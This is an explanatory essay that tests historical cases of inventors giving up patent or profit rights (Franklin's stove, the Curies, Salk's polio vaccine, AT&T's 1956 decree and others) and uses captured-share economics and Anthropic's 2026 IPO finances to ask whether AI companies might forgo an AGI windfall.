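# When Inventors Gave Up Enormous Private Gains, and What That Predicts for AGI Windfalls

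## Exclusive rights and the profits expected from advanced AI

An exclusive right is a legal or practical power to stop other people from using an invention. Inventors and their backers earn much of their money through such rights, because a buyer who can get the same thing from anyone will pay little more than it costs to make. Some creators of important technologies gave up their exclusive rights, or the income from them. The usual examples are the discoverers of insulin, Jonas Salk with the polio vaccine and Tim Berners-Lee with the World Wide Web. These cases are relevant again because a few companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) may come to earn more than any company before them, and some of their owners have already promised to give away much of their share. Whether the old cases help predict what will happen with AI depends partly on what the inventors held and what the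 AI companies and the people behind them hold now.

### How an invention becomes private income

The best-known exclusive right is the patent. An inventor describes something new in a public document, and in return the government lets the inventor sue anyone who makes, uses or sells it without permission. In most countries this right lasts for twenty years from the application. After that, anyone may use the published description to copy the invention.

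The holder of a trade secret publishes nothing, and the protection lasts as long as the secret does. The law protects the holder against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who finds the same method independently or works it out by taking the product apart. Secrecy therefore suits a manufacturing process better than a pill that any competent chemist can analyse. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes a text or a computer program. It covers only the particular wording or code, not the idea, so a competitor may write different code that does the same job.

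The owner of any of these rights can grant a licence, meaning permission to use the invention, usually for a fee or a percentage of sales. This lets a university or a lone inventor earn money from a product without manufacturing it. A licence can also be free. Some owners take out a defensive patent, meant to stop others from monopolising an invention or selling bad versions of it, and then let every competent maker use it. A patent is therefore poor evidence that its owner meant to get rich.

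The last route is to put the invention into a company and own shares in it. A share entitles its owner to part of any profits the company distributes, and usually to a vote. Its price depends on the profits that buyers expect over many years, so shareholders can become rich long before the company earns much, or even if it never does. For example, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced on November 20 that it had completed its first public sale of shares, selling 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. The company had reported an operating loss for its most recent quarter. The shares opened on the stock exchange at $111.50, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

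None of these devices gives the creator the whole value of an invention, because users, imitators and later inventors also benefit. The captured share is the part of the invention's total value to society that the creator receives as profit.

### Why AI developers rely on secrecy, computing power and shares

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data with many thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. A developer that wants to charge for access usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the model's output. It also keeps its training methods inside the company.

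Patents are poorly suited to AI, although AI companies do hold them. An applicant has to publish the method, which lets competitors use it in countries where the patent does not apply. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, so many claims to algorithms are uncertain. A company with a valid patent would also struggle to prove infringement, because the copying would happen inside a rival's data centre. Examination takes years, while a model can be out of date within months. Copyright protects the code that developers write, but it is unclear whether it extends to model weights, which no person wrote.

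Secrecy is also hard to maintain because people change jobs and researchers like to publish. Google's researchers described the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in a 2017 paper, and competitors built their products on it. A secret in this industry probably gives a company only a temporary lead.

Computing power is harder to copy than methods, because a newcomer who learned all of Anthropic's methods would still need the machines. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) pointed to a small number of firms with exceptional access to research talent, data and computing power. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. That is more than fifty times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

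Data-centre bills complicate any comparison between AI companies and earlier inventors. A patent holder can open an invention to everyone by signing a document and lose only the income from it, but an AI company that published its model weights would lose income and still owe those bills.

Those bills are also why shares matter. Developers pay for computing power largely with investors' money, which they raise by selling claims on future profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public listing. If a very large profit arrives, much of it will already belong to people who had no part in the invention.

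### AGI, windfalls and the 1% marker

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The definition is about work because a company selling a substitute for most human labour would have nearly the whole economy as its market. A windfall is an annual profit so large that only a transformative advance could produce it. O'Keefe and colleagues, who wanted firms to promise in advance to donate part of any such profit, suggested an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product, with profit measured before income taxes. They thought a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible".

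They gave three reasons for taking the possibility seriously. If machines replace workers, more of a company's income goes to its owners and less to wages. Serving one more customer costs an AI company little compared with building the system, which favours large firms. A system that can apply what it learned in one field to another also favours firms active in many fields. O'Keefe and colleagues also gave reasons for doubt. Skills might transfer badly between fields, in which case AI would produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one company dominating them all. Methods that need less data, or privacy rules that restrict the use of data, would weaken the advantage of size.

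A company could therefore build AGI without earning a windfall. If several companies reached AGI at about the same time and competed on price, most of the gain would go to their customers, and perhaps none of them would come near the threshold.

The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.35 trillion, so the 1% threshold is about $1.18 trillion. The threshold rises as the world economy grows. It would be $1.26 trillion under the projection of $126.3 trillion for 2026 in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and about $1.28 trillion under the IMF's October forecast of just over $128 trillion, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

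Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. At that rate, yearly revenue would be $32.6 billion, or one thirty-sixth of the marker. But the marker refers to profit, and Anthropic's profit is much further from it.

| Anthropic in 2026, as a yearly rate | Amount | Share of the $1.18 trillion marker |
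|---|---|---|
| First-half revenue, doubled | $32.6 billion | 2.8% |
| Third-quarter revenue, times four | $68 billion | 5.7% |
| Second-quarter operating profit, times four | $3.9 billion | 0.3% |
| Third-quarter adjusted operating profit, times four | about $10 billion | 0.9% |
| Third-quarter operating result, times four | loss of $2.3 billion | none |

The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and the cost of a programme that matches employees' donations. On that basis, Nolan gives an operating margin of 15%. A company with that margin would need about $7.9 trillion in revenue, nearly 7% of the world's annual output, to earn a windfall.

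Anthropic's net result was far worse, a loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, but it is a poor measure of the business because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes grew more valuable as the company did. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already and calls Anthropic profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months. But cash flow is a generous measure because it leaves out pay in shares, and Anthropic still lost $8.3 billion without the accounting charge. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is further from profit. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same period, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining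 Enormous Losses*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

A windfall is near enough to be worth considering. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and eight more quarters at that pace would take its yearly revenue, though not its profit, past the marker. Few companies keep up such growth, and Anthropic's own rate had already fallen from 144% the quarter before.

### Who could give something up

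"The company" is often shorthand for several groups of people whose interests differ, and each of them holds something else.

| Party | What it holds | What it could give up |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Knowledge of the methods; a salary | Higher pay elsewhere; secrecy, where the employer allows publication |
| Founders | Large shareholdings; often control | Shares, votes or both |
| Staff | Smaller shareholdings | Shares |
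| Investors | Shares they paid for | Part of their return |
| The company | Weights, trade secrets, computing contracts, cash | Exclusivity, high prices or a portion of profits |

Researchers at AI companies are the closest counterpart to the inventors in the familiar stories, but they have perhaps the least to give up. Their employment contracts normally assign inventions to the employer, so they have no patents to give away. Most of them can instead give away money from their shares, as other employees can.

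Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued these at $99.3 billion using the last private price. At the public sale price of $83, they would be worth about $140 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, but they can legally withdraw the pledge. Even if they keep it in full, its effect on the company's total profits is modest. The sale price valued Anthropic at more than $1.4 trillion (*Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, Milwaukee Sun, citing CNBC), so the founders own at most a tenth of the company and the pledge covers about 8% of it.

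Outside investors own far more than the founders do. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth over $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun, and neither has the founders' reasons for giving it up. People who bought shares in November paid a price that makes sense only if the company goes on to make large profits.

Profit and control also belong to different people. A control right is the power to decide what a company or technology does, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several that carry no claim to money. A company the founders set up holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest, generally elects the majority of the board. Employees other than the founders have a class of share that votes on only a few matters. Ordinary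 shares carry one vote each. Strategic business partners mainly hold shares with the same claim to profits but almost no vote.

The company holds the exclusive right that an inventor would once have held. Only the company can publish the weights or cut the price, and its directors would be spending other people's money if they did either. Anthropic's directors have some room to do so because it is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated public purpose. Anthropic has also set aside shares for a Public Benefit Fund, which could support charities or pay particular groups of people directly. According to Sataua, those shares were worth about $50 billion at the last private price.

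### The question and four conditions

Some inventors freely and knowingly gave up private gains that they could probably have had. The question is whether the companies and founders who may earn a windfall from AI are in similar circumstances. Four conditions seem likely to matter.

Ownership and funding are the first things to consider, because nobody can give away what belongs to an employer or a shareholder. A university scientist working with public money was in a different position from a chief executive who has sold shares to many Silicon Valley investors.

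Competition can make a company more or less willing to give up profits. An exclusive right is worth little if rivals have an equivalent product, and a company may then gain more from openness than from charging. But competition can also make generosity look unaffordable. Nolan reported that lower prices and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, which saved customers money but would be odd to call a gift.

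A promise to give up future profits is easier to make before anyone knows how large they will be. AI founders are unusual in that their windfall is still hypothetical, but their shares already have a daily market price.

The effect of the size of the stakes is the hardest to predict. Someone who would turn down a million dollars might not turn down a hundred billion, but the last ninety billion of that would add very little to anyone's comfort and may be easier to give up. No inventor has ever had the chance to refuse an annual profit of $1.18 trillion, so the historical cases offer weak evidence at most about how someone would respond to stakes that large.

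## What counts as giving up a gain

An inventor gave up a gain only if it was within reach and the inventor knowingly and freely refused it. Otherwise, the inventor's behaviour isn't evidence about AI windfalls. Some inventors turned down a patent, but others never thought of applying, learned from a lawyer that an application would fail, or worked for an employer that made the decision without them. Popular accounts tend to treat all of these people as generous.

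### Four tests

A case has to pass four tests to fit that definition.

1. The right was available. Under the law and the contracts of the time, the creator could probably have obtained an exclusive right, or the income from one.
2. The creator knew that it had value. Nobody needs to have foreseen the eventual sum, but the creator must have had reason to expect a substantial one.
3. The choice was free. The creator could have decided otherwise without defying a court or an employer, and without facing ruin.
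4. The creator did not simply take the gain in another form, such as a cash payment or a business advantage.

An inventor who couldn't get a patent fails the first test, one who didn't apply because the invention looked useless fails the second, one who was forced to give up the gain fails the third, and one who sold the rights fails the fourth. Some cases are hard to classify. The discoverers of insulin sold their patent rights to the University of Toronto for a token dollar each, so the sale was in substance a gift. Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web while working for CERN, the European physics laboratory, which had a claim to the software.

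The fourth test requires the most judgment, because nearly every famous inventor received something, whether a salary, a prize or a reputation. The test is whether the inventor received the reward in exchange for giving up the right. A Nobel Prize usually doesn't meet that description. Guglielmo Marconi shared the 1909 physics prize while holding valuable radio patents, so the prize was not a substitute for patents.

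None of the tests requires a noble motive. Someone who turns down a fortune because they dislike lawsuits has still turned it down. Motives are also poorly documented, since many of these stories come from the inventor, the inventor's family or an admirer, often decades later.

### Franklin, the Curies and Röntgen

Benjamin Franklin's stove is the clearest case of giving up a gain. In the early 1740s he designed an iron stove that heated a room with less wood. George Thomas, the governor of Pennsylvania, offered him a patent that would have made him the only legal seller for some years, but Franklin refused. He explained in his autobiography that people benefit from the inventions of others and should be glad to serve others with their own. He had no employer to overrule him, and his printing business already supported him well. He also had reason to expect sales, because his friend Robert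 Grace, to whom he had given the model, was casting the plates at a profit. A London ironmonger later patented a slightly altered version and, as Franklin heard it, made a small fortune, but Franklin did not contest the patent.

Franklin may have embellished the story, since he wrote this passage in 1788, more than forty years later, in a book that he hoped would instruct the young. The governor's patent would also have covered only one colony.

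Marie and Pierre Curie probably had more to lose. French law protected industrial processes, so although they could hardly have patented radium itself, a natural element, they might have patented their method of extracting minute quantities of it from tonnes of ore. According to the biography by their daughter Eve, Pierre raised the question of a patent when American engineers wrote to ask how the purification worked. Marie thought a patent would be contrary to the scientific spirit, Pierre agreed, and they sent the engineers the details. Marie later wrote that they had sacrificed a fortune that could have gone to their children.

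The timing weakens this case. The Curies had been publishing their methods since 1898, when radium had no market. Those methods were no longer new when they finally discussed a patent, so they may have been able to protect only later improvements. They chose freely, but they made the most important decision, to publish, before anyone knew what radium would be worth. In return, Émile Armet de Lisle, who opened a radium factory near Paris in 1904, lent them working space there, which helped their research but was hardly comparable to royalties.

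Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays in November 1895, is often cited as a similar case. Awesome Stories' *Jonas Salk Could You Patent the Sun*, for instance, compares Salk with him and states that Röntgen refused a patent. X-rays were a natural phenomenon, and Röntgen found them with a type of glass tube that many physics laboratories owned. He could perhaps have patented a device or a use, since the electrical company Siemens & Halske patented an improved X-ray tube within months. According to a later account by an engineer at AEG, another electrical company, Röntgen rejected a commercial arrangement because he believed discoveries belong to humanity. However, he had already given away most of what he could have claimed by publishing his first paper within eight weeks of the discovery, before any company had shown an interest. He left the money from his Nobel Prize to his university.

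All three cases easily pass the third test, and none of these people took an obvious substitute. The main doubt is whether they pass the first test. Scientists publish quickly because their careers reward it, and publication destroys most patent rights. A scientist can therefore give up a right routinely, weeks or years before learning what it was worth.

### When somebody else made the decision

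In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein, working at the British Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, found a way to produce monoclonal antibodies. Antibodies are proteins the body uses to recognise foreign substances. Köhler and Milstein fused a cell that makes one particular antibody with a cancer cell, which divides without limit, and this gave them an endless supply of identical antibodies. Many modern drugs and diagnostic tests depend on the method.

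The two scientists suspected that it would be useful, and in the last sentence of their paper they pointed to medical and industrial applications. But the National Research Development Corporation, the official body that handled inventions from publicly funded British research, had to decide whether to patent it. The Medical Research Council told the corporation about the work before the paper came out. The corporation had not acted by the time *Nature* published the paper in August 1975, which ended any chance of a British patent. American law allowed another year to apply. In October 1976, after that year had also passed, the corporation replied that it could not identify an immediate commercial use.

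Neither the scientists nor the corporation renounced anything. The decision whether to patent was the corporation's, and it failed to see the work's value. The missing patent was an administrative mistake, although some accounts present it as a gift to medicine.

Samuel Crompton, who completed the spinning mule in 1779, is better described as a seller with no bargaining power than as a benefactor. He knew the value of his machine, which made cotton yarn both fine and strong, and his neighbours in Lancashire were soon trying to spy on it. He had no money for a patent, and Richard Arkwright's existing patent on spinning with rollers, which the mule also used, might have blocked him anyway. A group of manufacturers promised to raise a subscription if he would show them the machine. He did, and received about £60. He later said he had to choose between destroying the mule and giving it to the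 public. Parliament awarded him £5,000 in 1812, when mules were running in hundreds of mills.

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), the owner of Bell Labs, had plenty of bargaining power. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment, seeking to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without charge, and to license later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than telephones. In return it kept Western Electric.

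The patents were real and AT&T knew their value, so the case passes the first two tests. It fails the other two because AT&T would not have opened its patents on those terms without the lawsuit, and it received something it valued more in exchange. A company's consent to such an order is therefore weak evidence of what it would do without pressure.

The most recent and most puzzling case is that of Bitcoin's creator, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, who released the software for free in January 2009. Researchers estimate from early transaction records that Nakamoto acquired about a million coins in the first year or so, when few others were competing for them. At $100,000 a coin, a price Bitcoin first reached in December 2024, the holding would be worth about $100 billion. Nakamoto stopped writing to other developers in 2011, and almost none of the coins have been moved.

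Nobody knows why Nakamoto's coins remain unspent. Nakamoto may be dead, may have lost the passwords, or may fear that a sale would reveal a name or lower the price. An owner who is alive and prefers not to sell has not given anything up either, because they could still sell. Nakamoto could have settled the question by sending the coins to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. Without such an act, the case should count neither for nor against the generosity of inventors.

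### Salk's polio vaccine

On April 12, 1955, scientists announced in Michigan that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was safe and effective. That evening the journalist Edward R. Murrow asked Salk on television who owned the patent. "Well, the people, I would say," Salk answered. He added that no patent existed and asked, "Could you patent the sun?"

There is good evidence that Jonas Salk had no polio vaccine patent to turn down, though the case of the organisation that paid him is more complicated. Many people still believe he turned down a fortune. The Salk Institute's *The day polio met its match* (2025) calls his decision an "act of altruism", and Techdirt's *67 Years Ago Today* (2020) stresses in its headline that he did not patent the vaccine.

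#### Who paid, and who could own the result

That organisation was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity now known as the March of Dimes. Brandt (1978), in *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity*, writes that Salk began his research on polio immunisation in 1951 under a Foundation grant. The Foundation had pioneered the mass appeal for small gifts, and 80 million people donated in the year the vaccine was unveiled, according to Brian Palmer's SBS article *Jonas Salk*. Palmer found that almost everyone in the Foundation agreed that the public had already paid for the vaccine and that patenting it for profit would make them pay twice. Salk's answer to Murrow therefore accurately described who had funded the work.

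The funding also limited what he could own. Charlotte DeCroes Jacobs, a biographer who had access to Salk's closed papers and the March of Dimes archive, said that no scientist could hold a patent on work the Foundation had funded (interview in History News Network's *Dr. Jonas Salk, the Knight in a White Lab Coat*). KQED's *Jonas Salk*, reporting on another interview with Jacobs, attributes the restriction to Salk's own agreement with the Foundation. If this is correct, Salk fails the first test regardless of what patent law allowed.

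Despite the restriction, the Foundation and Salk's employer, the University of Pittsburgh, both considered a patent of their own. The Los Angeles Times' *On Jonas Salk's 100th birthday, a celebration of his polio vaccine* recounts the episode from a 2005 history by David Oshinsky. Salk told the two institutions that his techniques were not new and that he had built on years of work by others. Their patent attorney reported that any patentable novelty would lie "within an extremely narrow scope and would be of doubtful value." Jane Smith, who wrote an earlier history of the vaccine, had found documents about the lawyers' inquiry in the Foundation's archive. Two historians therefore support the claim that lawyers examined the question and advised against applying.

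Salk may have been giving an honest technical opinion, but a scientist who wanted to prevent a patent would have had reason to say the same thing.

#### Was the vaccine patentable after all?

No patent examiner ever ruled on the vaccine, so defenders of the traditional story can reply that the attorney's prediction was too pessimistic.

Biological medicines were not beyond the reach of patents. *A U. S. Patent on Antitoxin* (1898), a notice in a medical journal, reported that the American patent office had granted Emil von Behring a patent on the process of making diphtheria antitoxin, after refusing him five times. (The notice called this "an outrage", which gives an idea of how doctors regarded such patents.)

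Salk's process also included something new, as Invention & Technology's *955* shows. Two of its main elements were old. Maurice Brodie had tested a polio vaccine killed with formaldehyde in 1935, and John Enders and his colleagues at Harvard had shown in 1949 how to grow the virus outside nerve tissue. But Salk's vaccine worked against all three types of the virus. He had also found that the virus lost its power to infect at a specific rate, so a manufacturer could monitor a batch and judge when it was safe, a kind of control Brodie didn't have.

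Other laboratories had great difficulty with Salk's method, which suggests that it was less obvious than his critics believed. Albert Sabin, who was developing a rival vaccine, said that anyone could do in a kitchen what Salk had done. But Albert Milzer, a scientist in Chicago, repeatedly found live virus when he tried to reproduce the vaccine, according to Brandt, and commercial manufacturers struggled too.

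A narrow patent on the controlled killing of the virus therefore seems possible. It might even have been worth something, because manufacturers badly needed a dependable recipe. But a process that is hard to copy is not necessarily new in law, and Salk's own publications were a further obstacle. He had described his first human trials in a medical journal in March 1953, and American law required inventors to apply within a year of publication. By the time Murrow asked his question, it was too late to patent anything in that paper. The attorney's advice looks reasonable, if perhaps cautious.

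#### What the Foundation gave up

Before the Foundation decided not to apply for a patent, it had committed itself to giving the formula and the production process to several drug companies free of charge, SBS reports. The lawyers' advice can therefore explain why there is no patent, but not why the Foundation was willing to give the process away.

Palmer thinks the Foundation probably consulted lawyers because it wanted a defensive patent, which it could use to stop companies from making unlicensed, low-quality vaccine. He is uncertain because nobody has found a document stating the purpose, but the manufacturing problems make his explanation plausible. Before the 1954 field trial, the Foundation and federal health officials agreed that a company had to produce eleven consecutive safe lots before anyone could use its vaccine. After the vaccine went on general sale in 1955, several lots from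 one company contained live virus and caused 260 cases of polio.

Sabin was less charitable, complaining to a friend that the Foundation behaved like "a commercial company with a vested interest in a certain patent". His complaint deserves somewhat less weight because the Foundation was promoting his rival's vaccine over his own. *Jonas Salk's 100th birthday and the conquest of polio* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) quotes Robert Cook-Deegan, an intellectual property scholar at Duke University, who argues that the Foundation's main reason for not applying for a patent was that it expected to fail. He cautions that nobody will ever know what the Foundation or the university would have done with a better chance of getting one.

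The Foundation probably gave away valuable know-how, and would probably have done so with or without a patent. This was admirable, but it is weak evidence of how private owners would behave. A charity has no shareholders, so any royalties would have gone back into its programmes. Free publication was also common in American medical research at the time. The U.S. Senate's *Preliminary Report on Patent Practices of the Dept of HEW* (1959) noted that the federal health department had traditionally preferred publishing its results to patenting them.

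#### What Salk himself would have done

The Tyee's *Jonas Salk* (2013) reports that Salk's son Peter found a 1955 patent application among his father's papers, with handwritten notes in which Salk questioned the value and ethics of making money from the vaccine. If the report is accurate, Salk had moral objections as well as technical ones, and somebody had drafted an application. But this is a single second-hand report, in an opinion article that does not quote the notes. The article also describes the research as government-funded with help from the March of Dimes, whereas other accounts give the donors the main role. The best evidence would be the annotated application and the text of Salk's grant agreement. Until a historian publishes both, it is plausible but unproven that he was privately willing to refuse a patent.

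Salk did receive a great deal of admiration. Some scientists regarded his remark about the sun as self-promotion, but the public loved him more for it. *5 Things You May Not Know About Jonas Salk* (Jacobs, 2015) describes ten thousand letters, telegrams and calls within a month of the announcement, and how the Foundation later financed the research institute that bears his name. Basil O'Connor, the Foundation's president, told Salk that he could not raise funds for the institute without Salk's fame. Still, that fame came from ending the fear of polio, and Salk would have had most of it even if the Foundation had owned a patent. He also told his secretary that he wished it had never happened to him.

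Salk's later career suggests that he did not oppose patents in principle. In the 1980s he worked on a treatment for HIV with Kevin Kimberlin, a venture capitalist. According to The Tyee, Kimberlin insisted on a patent, and Salk eventually accepted that the work would not get done without one. The funding had been different for the polio vaccine, which millions of donors had paid for in advance, so a patent seemed unnecessary and even improper.

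Sabin's oral polio vaccine, which replaced Salk's in the United States in the 1960s, may be a better example of a refusal. *Albert Bruce Sabin*, a biographical article, quotes him as saying that many people urged him to patent it and that he did not want to. He called the vaccine "my gift to all the world's children." The people who urged him apparently thought he could get a patent. However, the Foundation had also funded Sabin, so the rule Jacobs describes would have applied to at least part of his work.

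The table applies the four tests to each case. "Yes" means that the case passes.

| Case | Right available | Knew its value | Free choice | No substitute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's stove | Yes, in one colony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Curies' radium process | In part | Only after first publishing | Yes | Yes, apart from some help from industry |
| Röntgen's X-rays | In part, for devices or uses | Only after first publishing | Yes | Yes |
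| Köhler and Milstein's antibodies | Yes, but not to the scientists | Scientists in part; official body no | No, for the scientists | Yes |
| Crompton's spinning mule | Doubtful | Yes | Barely | No, about £60 |
| AT&T's patents, 1956 | Yes | Yes | No | No, it kept Western Electric |
| Bitcoin creator's coins | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing given up so far |
| Salk's polio vaccine: Salk | No | Probably | No, the decision was not his | Yes, for the most part |
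| Salk's polio vaccine: the Foundation | Doubtful for a patent; yes for know-how | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the gain was not private |
| Sabin's polio vaccine | Doubtful | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |

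## How much inventors gave up

Popular figures for what an inventor gave up are often far too high, because they include money that nobody could have collected. A forgone gain is what the inventor would have earned by keeping the exclusive right, minus what they earned after giving it up. The first amount can only be estimated, because the inventor never earned it.

### Estimating a forgone gain

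A reasonable estimate of what an inventor gave up starts with sales in the countries and years in which exclusive rights would have been in force. That figure should be lower than actual sales, because at a higher price some customers would have bought less or switched to a rival product. Most of the price covers the cost of making and selling the product, so the estimate should count only a royalty, at the percentage manufacturers pay to license a comparable invention. It should then discount income that would have arrived years later and subtract whatever the inventor earned because the invention was free, such as consulting fees.

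An invention is usually worth much more to society than its inventor could earn from it. Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens estimated in 2006 that polio vaccination brought the United States a net benefit of about $180 billion, mainly by saving the cost of treatment. Their estimate excludes the suffering and deaths that the vaccines prevented. No patent owner could have collected most of this money, because a seller can't find out what each family would pay and charge exactly that much. American patents also lasted only seventeen years at the time, while the benefits of vaccination continue today. Sabin's rival vaccine replaced Salk's well before seventeen years had passed.

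### The $7 billion polio vaccine

The Indian intellectual property firm BananaIP writes that Jonas Salk would have made $7 billion from a patent on the polio vaccine, and many other websites repeat the figure. It comes from an answer on Quora, a website where members of the public answer each other's questions, that *Forbes* published on August 9, 2012, and not from a historian or economist who had studied the vaccine's sales.

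The answer may not even have given $7 billion for Salk. According to Ethics Alarms' *Exemplary Ethical Conduct I'm Embarrassed I Didn't Know About Dept* (2013), *Forbes* estimated $2.5 billion for Salk and $5–6 billion for Sabin. Why Evolution Is True names the author as Amar Prabhu and gives Salk's loss as "over two billion dollars". Somebody may have added the estimates for the two vaccines, which total about $7.5 billion at the low end, and credited the sum to Salk. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same page is cited for such different numbers.

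Any estimate that Salk gave up billions requires generous assumptions. A patent would have to be valid and cover nearly every dose, but the lawyers who looked into it expected a narrow one at best. Buyers would have to accept a high royalty without buying less. And Salk would have to keep the income himself, which the terms of his funding probably ruled out.

A rough calculation gives a much smaller sum. Suppose American companies sold 400 million doses at $1 each before Sabin's vaccine replaced Salk's, and paid a 5% royalty. The patent's owner would have received $20 million, or roughly $230 million in today's money. The price and the royalty are guesses, but even a 20% royalty would have brought in less than $1 billion in today's money. Salk himself probably gave up almost no money.

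### Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated the captured share for the whole American economy in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that temporary monopoly profits are the reward for innovation. Nordhaus counted only the profit that companies earn by innovating, above a normal return on their capital.

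The two main quantities in his model are the share of an innovation's benefit that the innovator keeps at first and the speed at which competitors take that share away. For example, suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $8. A company that keeps 7% of the saving will charge $8.14, so it earns an extra 14 cents per unit and its customers save $1.86. As imitators learn the process, they push the price down towards $8.

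Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7% of an innovation's value, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, they therefore captured about 2.2% of its value. Innovation raised the yearly return on companies' capital by only about 0.19 percentage points.

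The 2.2% is an average, and it probably understates what the owner of a strong patent can earn. Nordhaus attributed all productivity growth to innovation, including improvements that nobody owned or tried to sell, and his estimate of the rate of decay was partly a judgement. But Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated in 2006 that companies had captured only about 5% of the value of their new, patented HIV drugs, even though patients had few alternatives and prices were notoriously high.

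The 2001 end date of Nordhaus's data is a bigger concern for AI, because Google and Facebook earned most of their profits later. It is also hard to infer much about the few companies at the very top from an average.

### A simple formula for the captured share

The same reasoning fits into a short formula. Suppose that an invention benefits society by the same amount, B, every year for ever. If r is the yearly discount rate, all those benefits together are worth B/r today. The inventor receives a share a of the benefit at first, and that share shrinks at a rate d, so the inventor's income is worth aB/(r + d). Dividing the inventor's income by the total gives the lifetime captured share:

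**captured share = ar / (r + d)**

An invention worth $100 a year is worth $2,000 in total at a discount rate of 5%. If the inventor starts with half of the yearly benefit and loses 20% of that income each year to competitors, the income is worth $200, or 10% of the total. If competitors never catch up, the income doesn't shrink and is worth $1,000, or 50%.

| Starting share (a) | Decay rate (d) | Time for profits to halve | Lifetime share, with r = 0.05 |
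|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 6 months | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 year | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 years | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Never | 50% |

The first row uses Nordhaus's two estimates, but the inventor's share comes to 1.4% rather than his 2.2% because the discount rate is low. A rate of about 9% would reproduce his result. A higher rate raises the inventor's share because the inventor earns most of the money early, while the public benefits for decades.

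How much an inventor gains depends heavily on how quickly others imitate the invention. An inventor who starts with a 50% share but loses the advantage within about a year ends up with little more than Nordhaus's average innovator.

### How quickly rivals catch up in AI

Whether AI companies will earn a windfall is therefore largely a dispute about d. Those who expect profits to erode point to open-weight models, which let customers avoid paying the developer of a closed one. (Some companies have commercial reasons to release their models this way.)

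*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open model's test score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and ran the tests typical of each. They found that the time open models took to match the closed model that started an era halved with each new era. Raschka's figures show no such trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, while in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Ergo was 175.

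The two results are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measured how long competitors took to catch up with one fixed target per era, while Raschka compared each open model with closed models that kept improving. Competitors may copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still be a few months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise puts the typical lag at about four months and describes a gap that "resets every release cycle". Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to the others.

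A lead in test scores gives a rough idea of d, though it is not the same as a lead in profits. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that such leads have a half-life of six to twelve months. With a starting share of 50%, that gives a lifetime share of 1.7% to 3.4%, as in the table. A company that developed one excellent model and then stopped would capture about the same share of the model's value as Nordhaus's innovators did of their innovations' value.

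In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), the technology executive and researcher Alvin Wang Graylin argues that most of the value will go to the companies that use AI and then, through lower prices, to their customers. He and two colleagues studied 51 cases in which organisations had introduced AI successfully, and attributed the large differences in results to how each organisation had changed its work, not to the model it used. If they are right, a model's developer has little power to demand a share of the savings. But the study covered only successes, and it did not measure what developers charged or earned.

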